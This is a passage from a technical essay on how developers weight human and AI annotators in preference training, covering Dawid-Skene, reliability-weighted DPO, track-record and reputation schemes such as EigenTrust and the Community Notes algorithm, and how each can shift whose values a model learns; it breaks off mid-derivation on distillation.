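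where the sums cover the items that teacher j judged.

3. Re-estimate the true answers, giving more weight to teachers with lower error rates:

$$\gamma_{it}\;\propto\; q_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where q_t is the average probability of answer t over all items.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

When there are two equally common answers and each teacher has a single accuracy, step 3 is the log-odds rule. A round never makes the recorded answers less probable under the model. The algorithm can still reach different results from different first guesses, but starting from vote shares usually leads it to the solution in which the majority is right.

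### How a minority view becomes an error

Suppose seven teachers agree on 70% of items and split five to two on the rest, with the same two always in the minority. The table shows what happens when the algorithm estimates one accuracy per teacher.

| Stage | Confidence in the majority's answer on split items | Accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the two | Share of total weight held by the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
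| First guess | 71.4% | 91.4% | 78.6% | 18.0% |
| After one re-estimate | 99.99% | 99.997% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| After two | almost 100% | almost 100% | 70.0% | 0.7% |

With equal votes, the two teachers in the minority would hold 28.6% of the weight. After more rounds of estimation, their share approaches zero, because the other five always match the inferred answers and so their log-odds weights grow without limit. A developer can prevent this by capping estimated accuracy, say at 98%. Each of the five then gets a weight of 3.89 and each of the two gets 0.85, which leaves the minority with about 8% of the total.

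If the split items are about drug doses and the two teachers keep missing the same warning, the reduction is appropriate. If the items are about euthanasia, the two may have made no mistakes. The algorithm produces the same weights in both cases because it uses only the pattern of votes.

The three-teacher formula gives perfect scores to whichever view two of the three teachers hold. If the developer applies it to two of the five majority teachers and one of the two minority teachers, the estimated accuracy is 100% for the majority teachers and 70% for the minority teacher. If the developer instead picks one majority teacher and both minority teachers, the estimates are 100% for the minority teachers and 70% for the majority teacher.

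Lower weights also affect questions unrelated to the original disagreement. Suppose the five split three to two on how to word a condolence letter, and the two minority teachers side with the smaller group. Their side would win four to three with equal votes, but it loses 9.5 to 11.7 with the capped weights, partly because two of its members dissented about euthanasia.

### Reliability learned during training

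Dawid-Skene runs before training and gives the student a cleaned set of answers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while the model trains. Their method applies to tasks with a fixed list of labels, such as whether a comment is a personal attack. Each teacher has an expertise value e_i between 0 and 1, and the model assumes that the teacher gives label y with probability

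$$e_i\,P_\theta(y)+\frac{1-e_i}{K},$$

where P_θ(y) is the model's own prediction and K is the number of labels. A teacher with e_i = 1 follows the model's prediction, and one with e_i = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together.

This approach works even when each item has only one label and Dawid-Skene has nothing to compare. The model learns from many teachers on similar items, and its prediction takes the place of the missing votes. If a teacher often contradicts that prediction, their estimated expertise e_i falls, and each contradicting label also counts less. For example, if e_i is 0.5 and there are two possible labels, a label to which the model gives a 90% chance has 64% of its usual influence on the model, while one with a 10% chance has 17%. Rationality parameters instead make a trusted teacher's surprising choices count for more.

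Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets labelled by real people. On the three where teachers varied widely in quality, it beat every alternative in all 12 settings, by 2.9 percentage points on average. When each Wikipedia comment had a single label for personal attacks, the medium-sized model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels, the method reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene and 84.9% for majority vote.

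But these pools were unusually uneven. Of the 4,048 workers in the personal-attack data, the researchers kept only the 150 who agreed most with the known answers and the 150 who agreed least. The method made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, which was labelled by trained raters of similar quality. In tests with simulated teachers, it beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 settings, by five points on average.

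The expertise values are less accurate when there are only two labels. On one two-option test, the method assigned expertise values between 0.28 and 0.44 to simulated teachers who were right 90% of the time, although it still ranked them above the unreliable ones. Training comparisons also usually have two options, so a developer should be wary of reading these values as accuracies. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they aim to recover a reference answer, and they distinguish this from work that treats disagreement as information. But one of their datasets consists of judgements about whether comments are toxic, and the jury system described earlier preserves disagreement about that kind of judgement.

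Huang and colleagues apply Dawid-Skene directly to comparisons between responses to infer which response is better, and drop the comparisons that come out as ties. They weight each remaining comparison in the DPO loss by how strongly its reliable teachers agree. The weight is one half for an even split and rises towards one as agreement increases.

The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, which Jha also used to compare experts and crowdworkers. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%. On a second benchmark, which corrects for the length of answers, the rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Results for other models and training methods ranged from a gain of 16 points to a loss of about one point. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's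 position in the record instead. Gains on that dataset may have little to do with knowing who the teachers are.

Part of the improvement may come from leaving out contested comparisons. The algorithm classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an equal vote. Removing comparisons that annotators said they were unsure about, without estimating anyone's reliability, raised the result on difficult prompts to 45.2%. Dropping a contested comparison isn't neutral, because it leaves the student's earlier behaviour on that question in place. The benchmarks don't measure whose preferences the student has learned.

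The reliability scores in MultiPref averaged 0.65, and a few annotators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these low scorers had judged very few comparisons, so the algorithm couldn't estimate their ability properly. A developer who takes such scores at face value would penalise annotators for having judged few comparisons.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight and don't use teachers' identities. If the current model thinks the recorded preference is right with probability p, a comparison with reliability w has the likelihood

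$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p).$$

At w = 1 the comparison counts as usual, at w = 0.5 it has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts as a vote for the other response. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's prediction differs strongly enough from the label. In the seven-teacher case, this would reduce the minority's influence only on the subjects where they dissent.

To simulate errors in their experiments with a language model, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 comparisons. They then measured how often the student's answers beat those of a student trained with DPO on the original labels. Students trained with ordinary DPO won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of the time, respectively, while those trained with the weighted version won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%. An existing correction method did equally well on average.

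The weights were much less precise than these results might suggest. When 10% of labels were reversed, 26% of the total correction fell on the reversed labels, and when 30% were reversed, 51% did. The rest fell on unchanged labels. Some of those may have been mistakes in the original data, since the method also won 52.8% of the time when no errors were added.

There is also a limit on what any method can find out from one judgement. Suppose a developer knows the true score gap d between two responses and wants to tell whether someone reversed a label, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues show that even the best possible test is wrong with probability

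$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This figure is 40% for a pair on which teachers split 60–40 and 12% for a gap of two points. Detection is therefore easiest on questions where most teachers agree and close to guessing where they are divided, which is where value disagreements are most common.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a teacher

The log-odds rule reverses the votes of a teacher who is usually wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn during training which teachers' votes to reverse. They use the rationality formula from the section on expertise, σ(η_i[r(y) − r(z)]), but learn η_i from the data and allow it to be negative. Training moves η_i towards a positive value if the teacher's choices match the reward model's scores, towards zero if the choices are random, and below zero if they consistently oppose the scores. A negative η_i reverses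 the teacher's votes.

The formula has the same two solutions as the three-teacher calculation. Reversing every score and every η_i leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, but the student then learns the opposite behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with all scores at zero and equal trust in every teacher, so the first step is close to an equal vote and the majority of teachers sets the direction.

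Hosseini and colleagues simulated all their teachers. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and either one random or one adversarial teacher, but never did with one reliable teacher and three adversaries. Across mixtures of ten teachers, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered adversaries. Starting from large random scores reduced success to 18% with three reliable teachers and one random one. They also report better results than equal weighting on four simulated control tasks, such as opening a door, but they didn't test language models.

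In these simulations, a teacher is adversarial if they oppose the reward the researchers chose in advance. Real pools of teachers have no such reference, and three people who sincerely disagree with a fourth would look just like the three adversaries.

Dawid-Skene can also invert a teacher, once that teacher's estimated accuracy falls below one half. Consider many questions like the care-home one, where 55 teachers rank the responses A-B-C and 45 rank them B-C-A. The first guess gives the larger group an accuracy of 70% and the smaller group 63%. After one re-estimate, the algorithm is almost certain that A beats both alternatives, and the accuracies become 100% and 33%. The algorithm now counts the 45 teachers' votes for B over A as votes for A. It also counts their votes for B over C as weak votes for C, although all 100 teachers prefer B to C. (B still beats C, because the larger group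 has much more weight.)

Inverting a teacher's votes corrects the data when the recorded votes are the opposite of the teacher's actual judgment. The teacher may have confused the two buttons, read a scale upside down, or deliberately picked the worse response. Such a teacher will also appear to prefer nonsense to a sensible answer, but a sincere dissenter won't, so a developer should check how the teacher votes on pairs where everyone else agrees before inverting anything. In the seven-teacher example, the two minority teachers' estimated accuracy stays above one half because all seven agree on 70% of the items. If the developer had collected only contested questions, that estimate would be zero, and training would count the minority's votes as support for the view they reject.

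### Teachers who contradict themselves

A developer can also repeat questions to test whether each teacher answers consistently. If a teacher answers the same two-option question twice, with independent mistakes and accuracy p, the answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a careless teacher who is right 70% of the time, this probability is 58%, so we'd expect about 12 matches over 20 repeated questions. Each of the two dissenters in the seven-teacher example also agrees with the majority 70% of the time, but would give the same answer on all 20 repeats.

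Ghafouri and colleagues found large inconsistencies in real data. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The researchers suggest that repeats make up 5–8% of each teacher's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would add roughly 5% to the cost.

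However, their harmfulness result, in which 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped, uses a different measure. It scores each person by how much their ratings varied between prompts on the same theme, relative to their usual variation. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

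Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about museum swords differently from one about building a bomb will look less consistent than someone who rates every question about weapons at 90. The measure may therefore favour people who apply blanket judgements, which could explain part of the 13-point difference. Repeating identical questions would avoid this.

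Even with a proper repeat test, filtering by consistency can change whose values count. People who find a question difficult may give different honest answers on different days, so removing them gives more influence to those who are certain. In the harm data, more consistent annotators tended to judge more strictly. Demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the variation in consistency, so a developer could remove a large share of the more permissive annotators without seeing any change in the pool's mix of ages, genders or ethnicities.

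The test also misses errors that a teacher makes consistently. A teacher who always prefers the better-written response, even when it is wrong, will pass, and so will one who consistently mixes up the two buttons. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting teachers by consistency improves the reward model that developers train afterwards.

### Allowing for more than one opinion

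Dawid-Skene assumes that teachers err independently, which a developer can check. If the two dissenters erred independently and were each 70% accurate, both would be wrong on 9% of items and exactly one on 42%. In the example, they disagree with the majority together on 30% of items and never separately, which chance couldn't explain over a few hundred items.

The pattern shows that the two teachers share something, which might be a value or a misconception. The developer can try to tell which by giving all seven teachers the relevant facts and asking again. If the dissent disappears, it was probably an error, but if it remains, a model that assumes a single true answer is the wrong one to use.

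Some methods learn several standards of judgement at once. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for robot control with four scoring components, called experts, and a network that weights them. The study used real crowdsourced comparisons of robot movements, on which people often disagreed. The method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, though not the highest score on every task.

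The network chooses the mixture based on the movement alone, with no information about who judged it. This helps when people judge running by one standard and grasping by another. When two people disagree about the same movement, the model still gives it one score. An equivalent model for the care-home question would have four ways of scoring the responses but still produce a single ranking.

To represent disagreement between people, the model has to sort the teachers. Suppose there are several groups, each with its own reward model r_g, and let λ_g be the share of teachers in group g. The probability of teacher i's comparisons is then

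$$\sum_g \lambda_g \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i}\sigma\big(r_g(x,y^+)-r_g(x,y^-)\big).$$

The fitting procedure resembles Dawid-Skene, but it estimates which group each teacher belongs to instead of which answer is true. It fits a reward model to each group, moves each teacher towards the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats these two steps. In the seven-teacher example, it can separate the five from the two, so that each group's model fits its members' votes.

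A developer could then estimate reliability within each group, and reduce a teacher's weight for disagreeing with people who otherwise share their views. The two dissenters would score as highly as the five, while a careless member of either group would still score lower. The result depends on how many groups the developer allows. The dissenters look careless again if there is only one group, while seven groups would put each teacher alone, so the method would treat every mistake as a difference of opinion and could not detect errors.

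## Weighting teachers by track record and reputation

A *track record* is a teacher's past score on questions whose answers were set in advance or became known later. Weighting by track record lets a teacher earn a high weight while disagreeing with the rest of the pool. By contrast, methods based on agreement can't reliably reward the one teacher who caught a mistake that everyone else missed.

### Weights that shrink with each mistake

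The usual way to turn a running score into a weight is an algorithm called *multiplicative weights*. Every teacher starts with a weight of 1. Each time an answer comes in, the developer multiplies the weight of every teacher who got it wrong by e^(−ε), where ε is a learning rate. After M_i mistakes, teacher i's weight is

$$w_i = e^{-\varepsilon M_i}.$$

Suppose one teacher has made 30 errors in 100 questions, another has made 40, and ε is 0.1. Their weights are e⁻³ and e⁻⁴, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, so the better teacher gets 73% of the total weight. The log-odds rule, with accuracies of 70% and 60%, would give a ratio of 2.1 to 1.

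The two rules give increasingly different weights as the record gets longer. If one teacher makes 300 errors in 1,000 questions and the other makes 400, their accuracies are the same as before, so the ratio of the log-odds weights is still 2.1. The ratio of the multiplicative weights is now about 22,000 to 1. The multiplicative algorithm puts almost all the weight on the best teacher, while the log-odds rule combines several.

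In exchange, the developer gets a guarantee that holds however the teachers make their mistakes. They can copy each other, get tired or improve with practice. Suppose the developer follows one teacher on each question, drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Let M be the expected number of mistakes over T questions, M* the number made by the best of the N teachers, and M − M* the *regret*. Then

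$$M \;\le\; M^{*} + \frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon T}{8}.$$

The proof uses the total weight, which starts at N. If the teachers who get a question wrong hold a share q of the weight, the total is multiplied by 1 − q + qe^(−ε), which is at most e^(−εq + ε²/8). Over all the questions, the shares q add up to M, so the final total is at most N·e^(−εM + ε²T/8). It is also at least the best teacher's final weight, e^(−εM*). Combining these two bounds and taking logarithms gives the result.

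For the two teachers and 100 questions, the bound is 38 mistakes, which is too loose to be useful because choosing between them by coin toss would give 35. For 1,000 questions, the bound is 319, against 350 for the coin toss. With N teachers and T questions, the learning rate that minimises the bound is √(8 ln N / T), and the regret, meaning the extra mistakes compared with the best teacher, is then at most √(T ln N / 2). For 100 teachers and 10,000 questions, that is about 1.5 extra mistakes per hundred questions. Because the guarantee is relative to the best teacher, it offers no protection when the whole pool is wrong about a subject.

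### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Short records can mislead. If two teachers are both right 65% of the time, luck alone will separate them by ten or more errors in 100 questions about 16% of the time. Economists have seen the same problem for decades when combining forecasts. A simple average often does as well as an average with weights estimated from past errors, or better, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. The ideal weights would improve on the simple average, but errors in estimating them can make the result worse.

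Weighting can improve on equal votes when there are enough scored questions. In a 2015 study of 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, David Budescu and Eva Chen measured how much each person improved or worsened the crowd's forecast and gave weight only to those who improved it. This beat equal weights. It also beat weights based on individual accuracy, probably because an accurate forecaster who repeats what everyone else thinks adds little.

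Roger Cooke, at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for scored expert judgement. For each uncertain quantity, such as the failure rate of a valve, experts state a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Some of the quantities are tests whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. With 20 test quantities, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the 95th. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

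The score falls steeply as calibration worsens. An expert with two, eight, eight and two true values in the four ranges scores 0.62, while an overconfident expert with five in each scores about 0.00014. Cooke's method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and gives zero weight to experts below a cut-off. A panel of ten can therefore depend on only two or three people.

Early comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours weighting. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected to this in 2008. In 14 studies, he left out one test question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that leaving out a question lowers the weight of the experts who did well on it. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke divided the test questions of 33 later studies into larger training and test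 sets. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies on the original questions and in 26 on held-out ones.

That result reflects both calibration and how narrow the panels' ranges were. On held-out questions, the weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence could keep equal weights based on the same 33 studies.

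### Tests that the developer writes

Most questions that teachers judge never have an outcome to check their judgments against. Developers therefore mix in *golden questions*, whose answers they have fixed in advance, and score the teachers on those. The score measures accuracy when the questions are about drug doses, but when they are about tone, tact or values, it measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers, as a test of moral expertise does.

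A few such questions can change what the student learns. Suppose three of the test questions resemble the care-home case, and the developer has marked B, the response that weighs considerations, as correct. The 55 teachers who prefer a recommendation will each make three more errors than the other 45. With multiplicative weights and ε at 0.1, each of the 45 then counts 1.35 times as much as each of the 55. Under majority labels, a ratio of 1.22 was enough to change the result, so the student learns to give B. The developer's choice of correct answer has in effect acted as a vote, although it appears in the record only as some teachers' low test scores.

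Ordinary users are harder to test, because the company can't choose what they ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose grading them by whether they prefer the stronger of two models. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. In the proposal, the two responses come from different models. If μ is the rate at which attentive users prefer the stronger model, a user with attentiveness a_j prefers it with probability

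$$\tfrac12 + a_j\big(\mu - \tfrac12\big).$$

A user who clicks at random has an attentiveness of 0 and picks the stronger model half the time. If μ is 0.74 and each person makes 50 comparisons, an attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random one about 25 times. Counting users as attentive if they pick it 32 or more times would misclassify about 4% of attentive users and 3% of random ones. The developer can do this without knowing which response was better in any particular comparison.

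Choice rates alone can't separate μ from attentiveness. Fully attentive users with a μ of 0.6 produce the same data as users with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts estimate μ by labelling a few dozen examples, and in their main analysis they assume μ is the same for every user.

The test of this idea used 400 simulated users. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, and a coin toss decided the careless users' choices. Training only on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the student's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points in all four main settings. The filter made no difference when both responses came from the same model.

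Every attentive user in that simulation had the same taste, because a single reward model made all their choices. Real users might sometimes prefer the weaker model's answers because they are shorter or less cautious. Someone who preferred them half the time would get an attentiveness of zero, the same as a person who never read the answers. The weighting therefore gives more influence to users who share the taste used to judge which model was stronger.

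### A track record for value judgements

In the care-home case, no outcome will show whether the assistant should have made a recommendation. A developer who wants a track record on such questions has to find a substitute for outcomes.

One possible standard for scoring teachers is their own later judgement. The developer could give teachers a week, the relevant facts and the strongest arguments on each side, then ask them again. A teacher's score would be the share of first verdicts that survived. Because each teacher supplies the standard, people on both sides of a dispute can score 100%. But someone who never reconsiders anything can also score 100%, while someone who learns from a good argument loses voting weight. Whoever writes the arguments also influences the second verdict. Where the developer has a considered verdict, it makes more sense to train on it than to use it to grade the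 hasty one, so the score is useful mainly for weighting verdicts on questions that nobody has revisited.

Teachers could also be scored on how well they predict other teachers' judgments. If one teacher expects 57% of the pool to prefer A over B, another expects 80%, and the actual figure is 55%, the first teacher was closer. A teacher who prefers B can still earn a perfect score, unlike in a test of agreement. But the score measures knowledge of public opinion, and someone who predicts opinion well doesn't necessarily give good advice. If the developer wants the student to follow public opinion, the useful contribution from these teachers is their predictions, which can go into the training data without changing the weight of their votes.

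Sometimes there is a record of how people received something. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two papers will get the stronger response from other scientists, as measured by citations. A developer could score human teachers in the same way. For the care-home question, the developer could ask families a year later whether the advice had helped. But families can't know how the year would have gone under different advice, and people often come to terms with whatever they decided.

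All of these tests replace the value question with a factual one that has an answer. Only people who accept that substitution have reason to give a high-scoring teacher more weight, and the 55 and the 45 may disagree about that too.

### Trust from trusted teachers

A teacher's *reputation* is computed from how other teachers rate or agree with them, so it requires no known correct answers. *A Robust Reputation-Based Group Ranking System and Its Resistance to Bribery* (Saúde, Boratto and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version that works much like the Dawid-Skene algorithm, but sets weights by how close a person's ratings are to everyone else's. Suppose 55 people rate every item 1 and the other 45 rate every item 0. If reputation is 1 minus 0.9 times a person's distance from the weighted average, that average settles at 0.73, compared with a plain average of 0.55. Saúde and colleagues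 object that such systems average out smaller groups, and they compute separate rankings for clusters of similar people.

Other systems let people, web pages or computers vouch for each other. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, scores a page by the links it receives and counts links from high-scoring pages for more. EigenTrust applies the same idea to computers that share files. If T_ij is the share of teacher i's trust that goes to teacher j, the scores t satisfy

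$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}.$$

The definition is circular, but it usually has exactly one solution. A computer can find it by giving every teacher the same score, then repeatedly passing the scores on according to the trust shares until they stop changing. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with a chain of judges. One teacher serves as judge and picks the next judge according to their trust shares, the next judge does the same, and so on. A teacher's score is the share of the time they spend as judge.

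Influence can quickly concentrate in a few teachers. Suppose each of 99 teachers gives 20% of their trust to one admired colleague and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The colleague gives all of their trust to one friend in the pool. The colleague ends up with 16.7% of the total influence and the friend with 17.2%, while each of the other 98 has about 0.7%. By the formula for effective sample size given earlier, this pool of 100 is equivalent to about 16 equally weighted teachers. The friend has the most influence, and nearly all of it comes from the colleague's trust.

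Recursive trust can also favour a closed group. Suppose the 55 care-home teachers who want a recommendation give each other 90% of their trust, and the other 45 give each other 70% of theirs. The scores settle when equal amounts of trust flow in each direction between the groups, which leaves the larger group with 75% of the total. That is above the two-thirds at which A overtakes B in a fit to vote shares. If both groups kept 80% of their trust within the group, each would hold half the total, whatever their sizes.

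To limit such effects, designers usually mix in a fixed amount of trust from outside. They can share it equally among all teachers or give it to a list of people they already trust. If they use a list, everyone's score depends partly on who is on it.

The case for recursion assumes, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, that whoever behaves best by some standard also judges best by it. They apply the method to language models that judge each other's answers. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, it recovered the models' ranking without using the correct answers, so the assumption held reasonably well there. They doubt that it always holds, and suggest that kind models are probably good judges of kindness but that plainspoken ones may not be good at judging plain speaking.

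A voting system can also combine track record and reputation into one score. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs such a system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Each agent's weight is an average of its EigenTrust score and the proportion of its past results that were positive, kept within an upper and a lower limit. In simulations with 100 agents, the full system had a precision of 0.826 under moderate adversity, compared with 0.791 for majority voting, and 0.807 under severe adversity, compared with 0.740. The full system also hides votes until everyone has voted, which contributed more to precision than reputation did.

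Those simulations had correct answers. However, an agent's score also rises when its vote matches the group's final decision, which the weights help determine. If 55 agents always outvote the other 45, and every agent's score starts as one success and one failure, then after eight votes each majority agent scores 90% and each minority agent scores 10%. The majority therefore holds 92% of the total for this part of the weight.

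*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes YourView, an Australian website where people could debate policy proposals before the 2013 election. For each proposal, the site showed the unweighted percentage in favour and a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most weight to participants with the highest credibility scores. Readers could therefore see how much the weighting had changed the result. A trained student gives only one answer, so a developer would have to publish the comparison separately.

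### The Community Notes algorithm

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses past ratings to reward agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to Mohammadi et al. (2026), the pilot version chose the notes with the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to favour notes by people from their own side, so the designers switched to the current algorithm.

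As Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set it out, the basic model predicts that rater u will give note n the rating

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the general average and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The *note intercept* i_n is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. The computer chooses all the numbers together to predict the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values, and nobody labels the raters as left or right.

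In the table, μ is 0.5, one side's raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other side's −1, and all are equally generous.

| Note | Helpful ratings, + side | Helpful ratings, − side | Share helpful | Note intercept | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Second | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Third | 18 of 18 | no ratings | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

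The first note has more support than the second, but viewpoint explains all of that support. The third note has ratings from only one side, so the data can't show whether it is good or partisan, and how the model explains its support depends on the penalties. The penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.03), so the model attributes five-sixths of the support to viewpoint. Unanimous approval from one side therefore raises a note's intercept very little.

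In a pool with two clear sides, the intercept is roughly the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ. The size of each side doesn't affect it, as with max-min training. Suppose all 55 care-home teachers find A helpful and 80% of them find B helpful. Of the other 45 teachers, all find B helpful, 60% find C helpful and none find A helpful. The intercepts are 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.2 for C, so B ranks first.

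Max-min can also rank statements by their lowest approval rate in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used both this rule and the Community Notes algorithm in work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The two methods can produce different rankings. A statement approved by 100% of one group and 40% of the other has a higher intercept in the Community Notes algorithm than one approved by 60% of each, but max-min ranks the second statement higher.

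*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether statements win support across camps by being vague, using a max-min score for each statement in four sets of public consultations run on the Polis software. More ambiguous statements did not reliably score higher in any of the four. This is reassuring for statements that people write for each other, but a model trained to maximise the score might find forms of vagueness that people rarely use.

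Placing all raters on a single viewpoint line is a stronger assumption. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along this second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their intercepts were low in both the one-line and two-line models. But when two people with the same politics and opposite views of the health authorities both find a note helpful, a one-line model doesn't count this as agreement across a divide.

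For a student trained on such ratings, the choice of line determines which disagreements count. Care-home teachers, for example, might divide by age or religion rather than politics. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) give a reason for keeping one line: most raters score fewer than 1% of notes, so extra lines may fit noise.

Goyal and colleagues object that the algorithm gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality once it has removed viewpoint. They multiply the note's quality by a sensitivity ρ_u for each rater, estimated from how closely that rater's judgements, with viewpoint removed, follow the notes' estimated quality. This makes reputation matter again, though a rater can't earn it simply by siding with one camp. On 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 American election, the new method needed 26–40% fewer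 ratings to match the original's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy means closeness to an estimate from many ratings, because no independent measure of quality exists. They also report that the change made coordinated attacks less effective.

### Training on Community Notes ratings

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used these ratings to choose among notes written by a language model. They trained a neural network on 2.1 million ratings to predict how a particular person would rate a particular note. For each post, GPT-4o-mini then wrote 100 drafts that combined existing notes. The network predicted how a random jury would rate each draft, and the Community Notes algorithm turned those predictions into a score. Separate checks removed drafts with biased language, speculation or new links.

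On 100 posts, participants preferred the highest-scoring draft to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The language model's fluency could explain much of that preference, so De and colleagues also compared the chosen drafts with summaries that the same model had written without scoring. Participants rated the chosen drafts as more helpful 61.5% of the time. The 61.5% figure is the better estimate of what the ratings contributed, although it also includes the effect of the separate checks.

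The network in this system acts as a reward model, but the language model's parameters stay fixed. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training the language model as the next step, using predicted ratings from many types of user instead of a single predicted bridging score. It calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. Such training would optimize against the predictor far more strongly than choosing among 100 drafts does. When De and colleagues tested their predictor on past posts, its top choice was the note with the highest actual score 70% of the time.

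X now lets AI systems submit Community Notes, which human contributors rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes one form of this, in which a model drafts a note and revises it as ratings and suggestions arrive. The feedback changes the note rather than the model. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated notes by language models more positively than notes by humans. In the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes reached the status required for X to display them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI accounts may choose easier posts, so the gap doesn't measure writing quality alone. These results show that models can write for a divided audience, but they don't isolate the effect of training on the audience's ratings.

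### What each scheme favours

| Scheme | What raises a teacher's influence | Effect in the care-home case |
|---|---|---|
| Track record on settled questions | Being right | None, since nothing settles the question |
| Developer's test questions | Matching the developer's answers | Moves towards the response the developer marked correct |
| Grading users by model comparisons | Preferring the model that others consider stronger | Moves towards the stronger model's habits |
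| Recursive trust | Trust from teachers who already have it | Favours A if the larger group keeps enough of its trust |
| Community Notes | Belonging to the side with fewer raters | Favours B, which both groups find helpful |

The choice matters most when one side has a fact wrong. Suppose a note correctly reports that a drug failed its trial, and 95% of one camp rates it helpful but only 10% of the other, which distrusts the regulator. The note's intercept would be about 0.03, so it would almost certainly stay hidden, and a student trained on that score would learn to avoid the subject or soften the claim. Weighting raters by their track record on earlier drug trials would favor those who had judged such reports correctly, and the student would learn to state the result. With recursive trust, what the student learned would depend on which camp held more trust before the trial.

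## AI models as the teachers

Most of the teachers so far have been people, but AI models can take their place in two ways. A model can judge which of two responses is better, and its comparisons can then train a reward model or train the student directly through DPO. A model can also teach by *distillation*, in which the student learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word. Unlike a comparison, which records only which response won, these probabilities also show how close the teacher's choice between words was.

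### What equal weights mean in distillation

Suppose two teacher models have equal weight. When users ask the care-home question, one recommends a course of action half the time, and the other does so one time in a thousand. How often the student should make a recommendation depends on how developers measure its distance from the teachers. They usually use the KL divergence, which gives different results in each direction.

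Let q_k(y) be the probability that teacher k gives to response y, p(y) the student's probability, and w_k the teachers' weights, which add up to one. Measured from the teachers to the student, the total divergence is

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p)=\text{constant}-\sum_y\Big(\sum_k w_k\,q_k(y)\Big)\log p(y).$$

This is lowest when p(y) equals the sum in brackets, the arithmetic average of the teachers' probabilities. In the other direction, from the student to the teachers, it is

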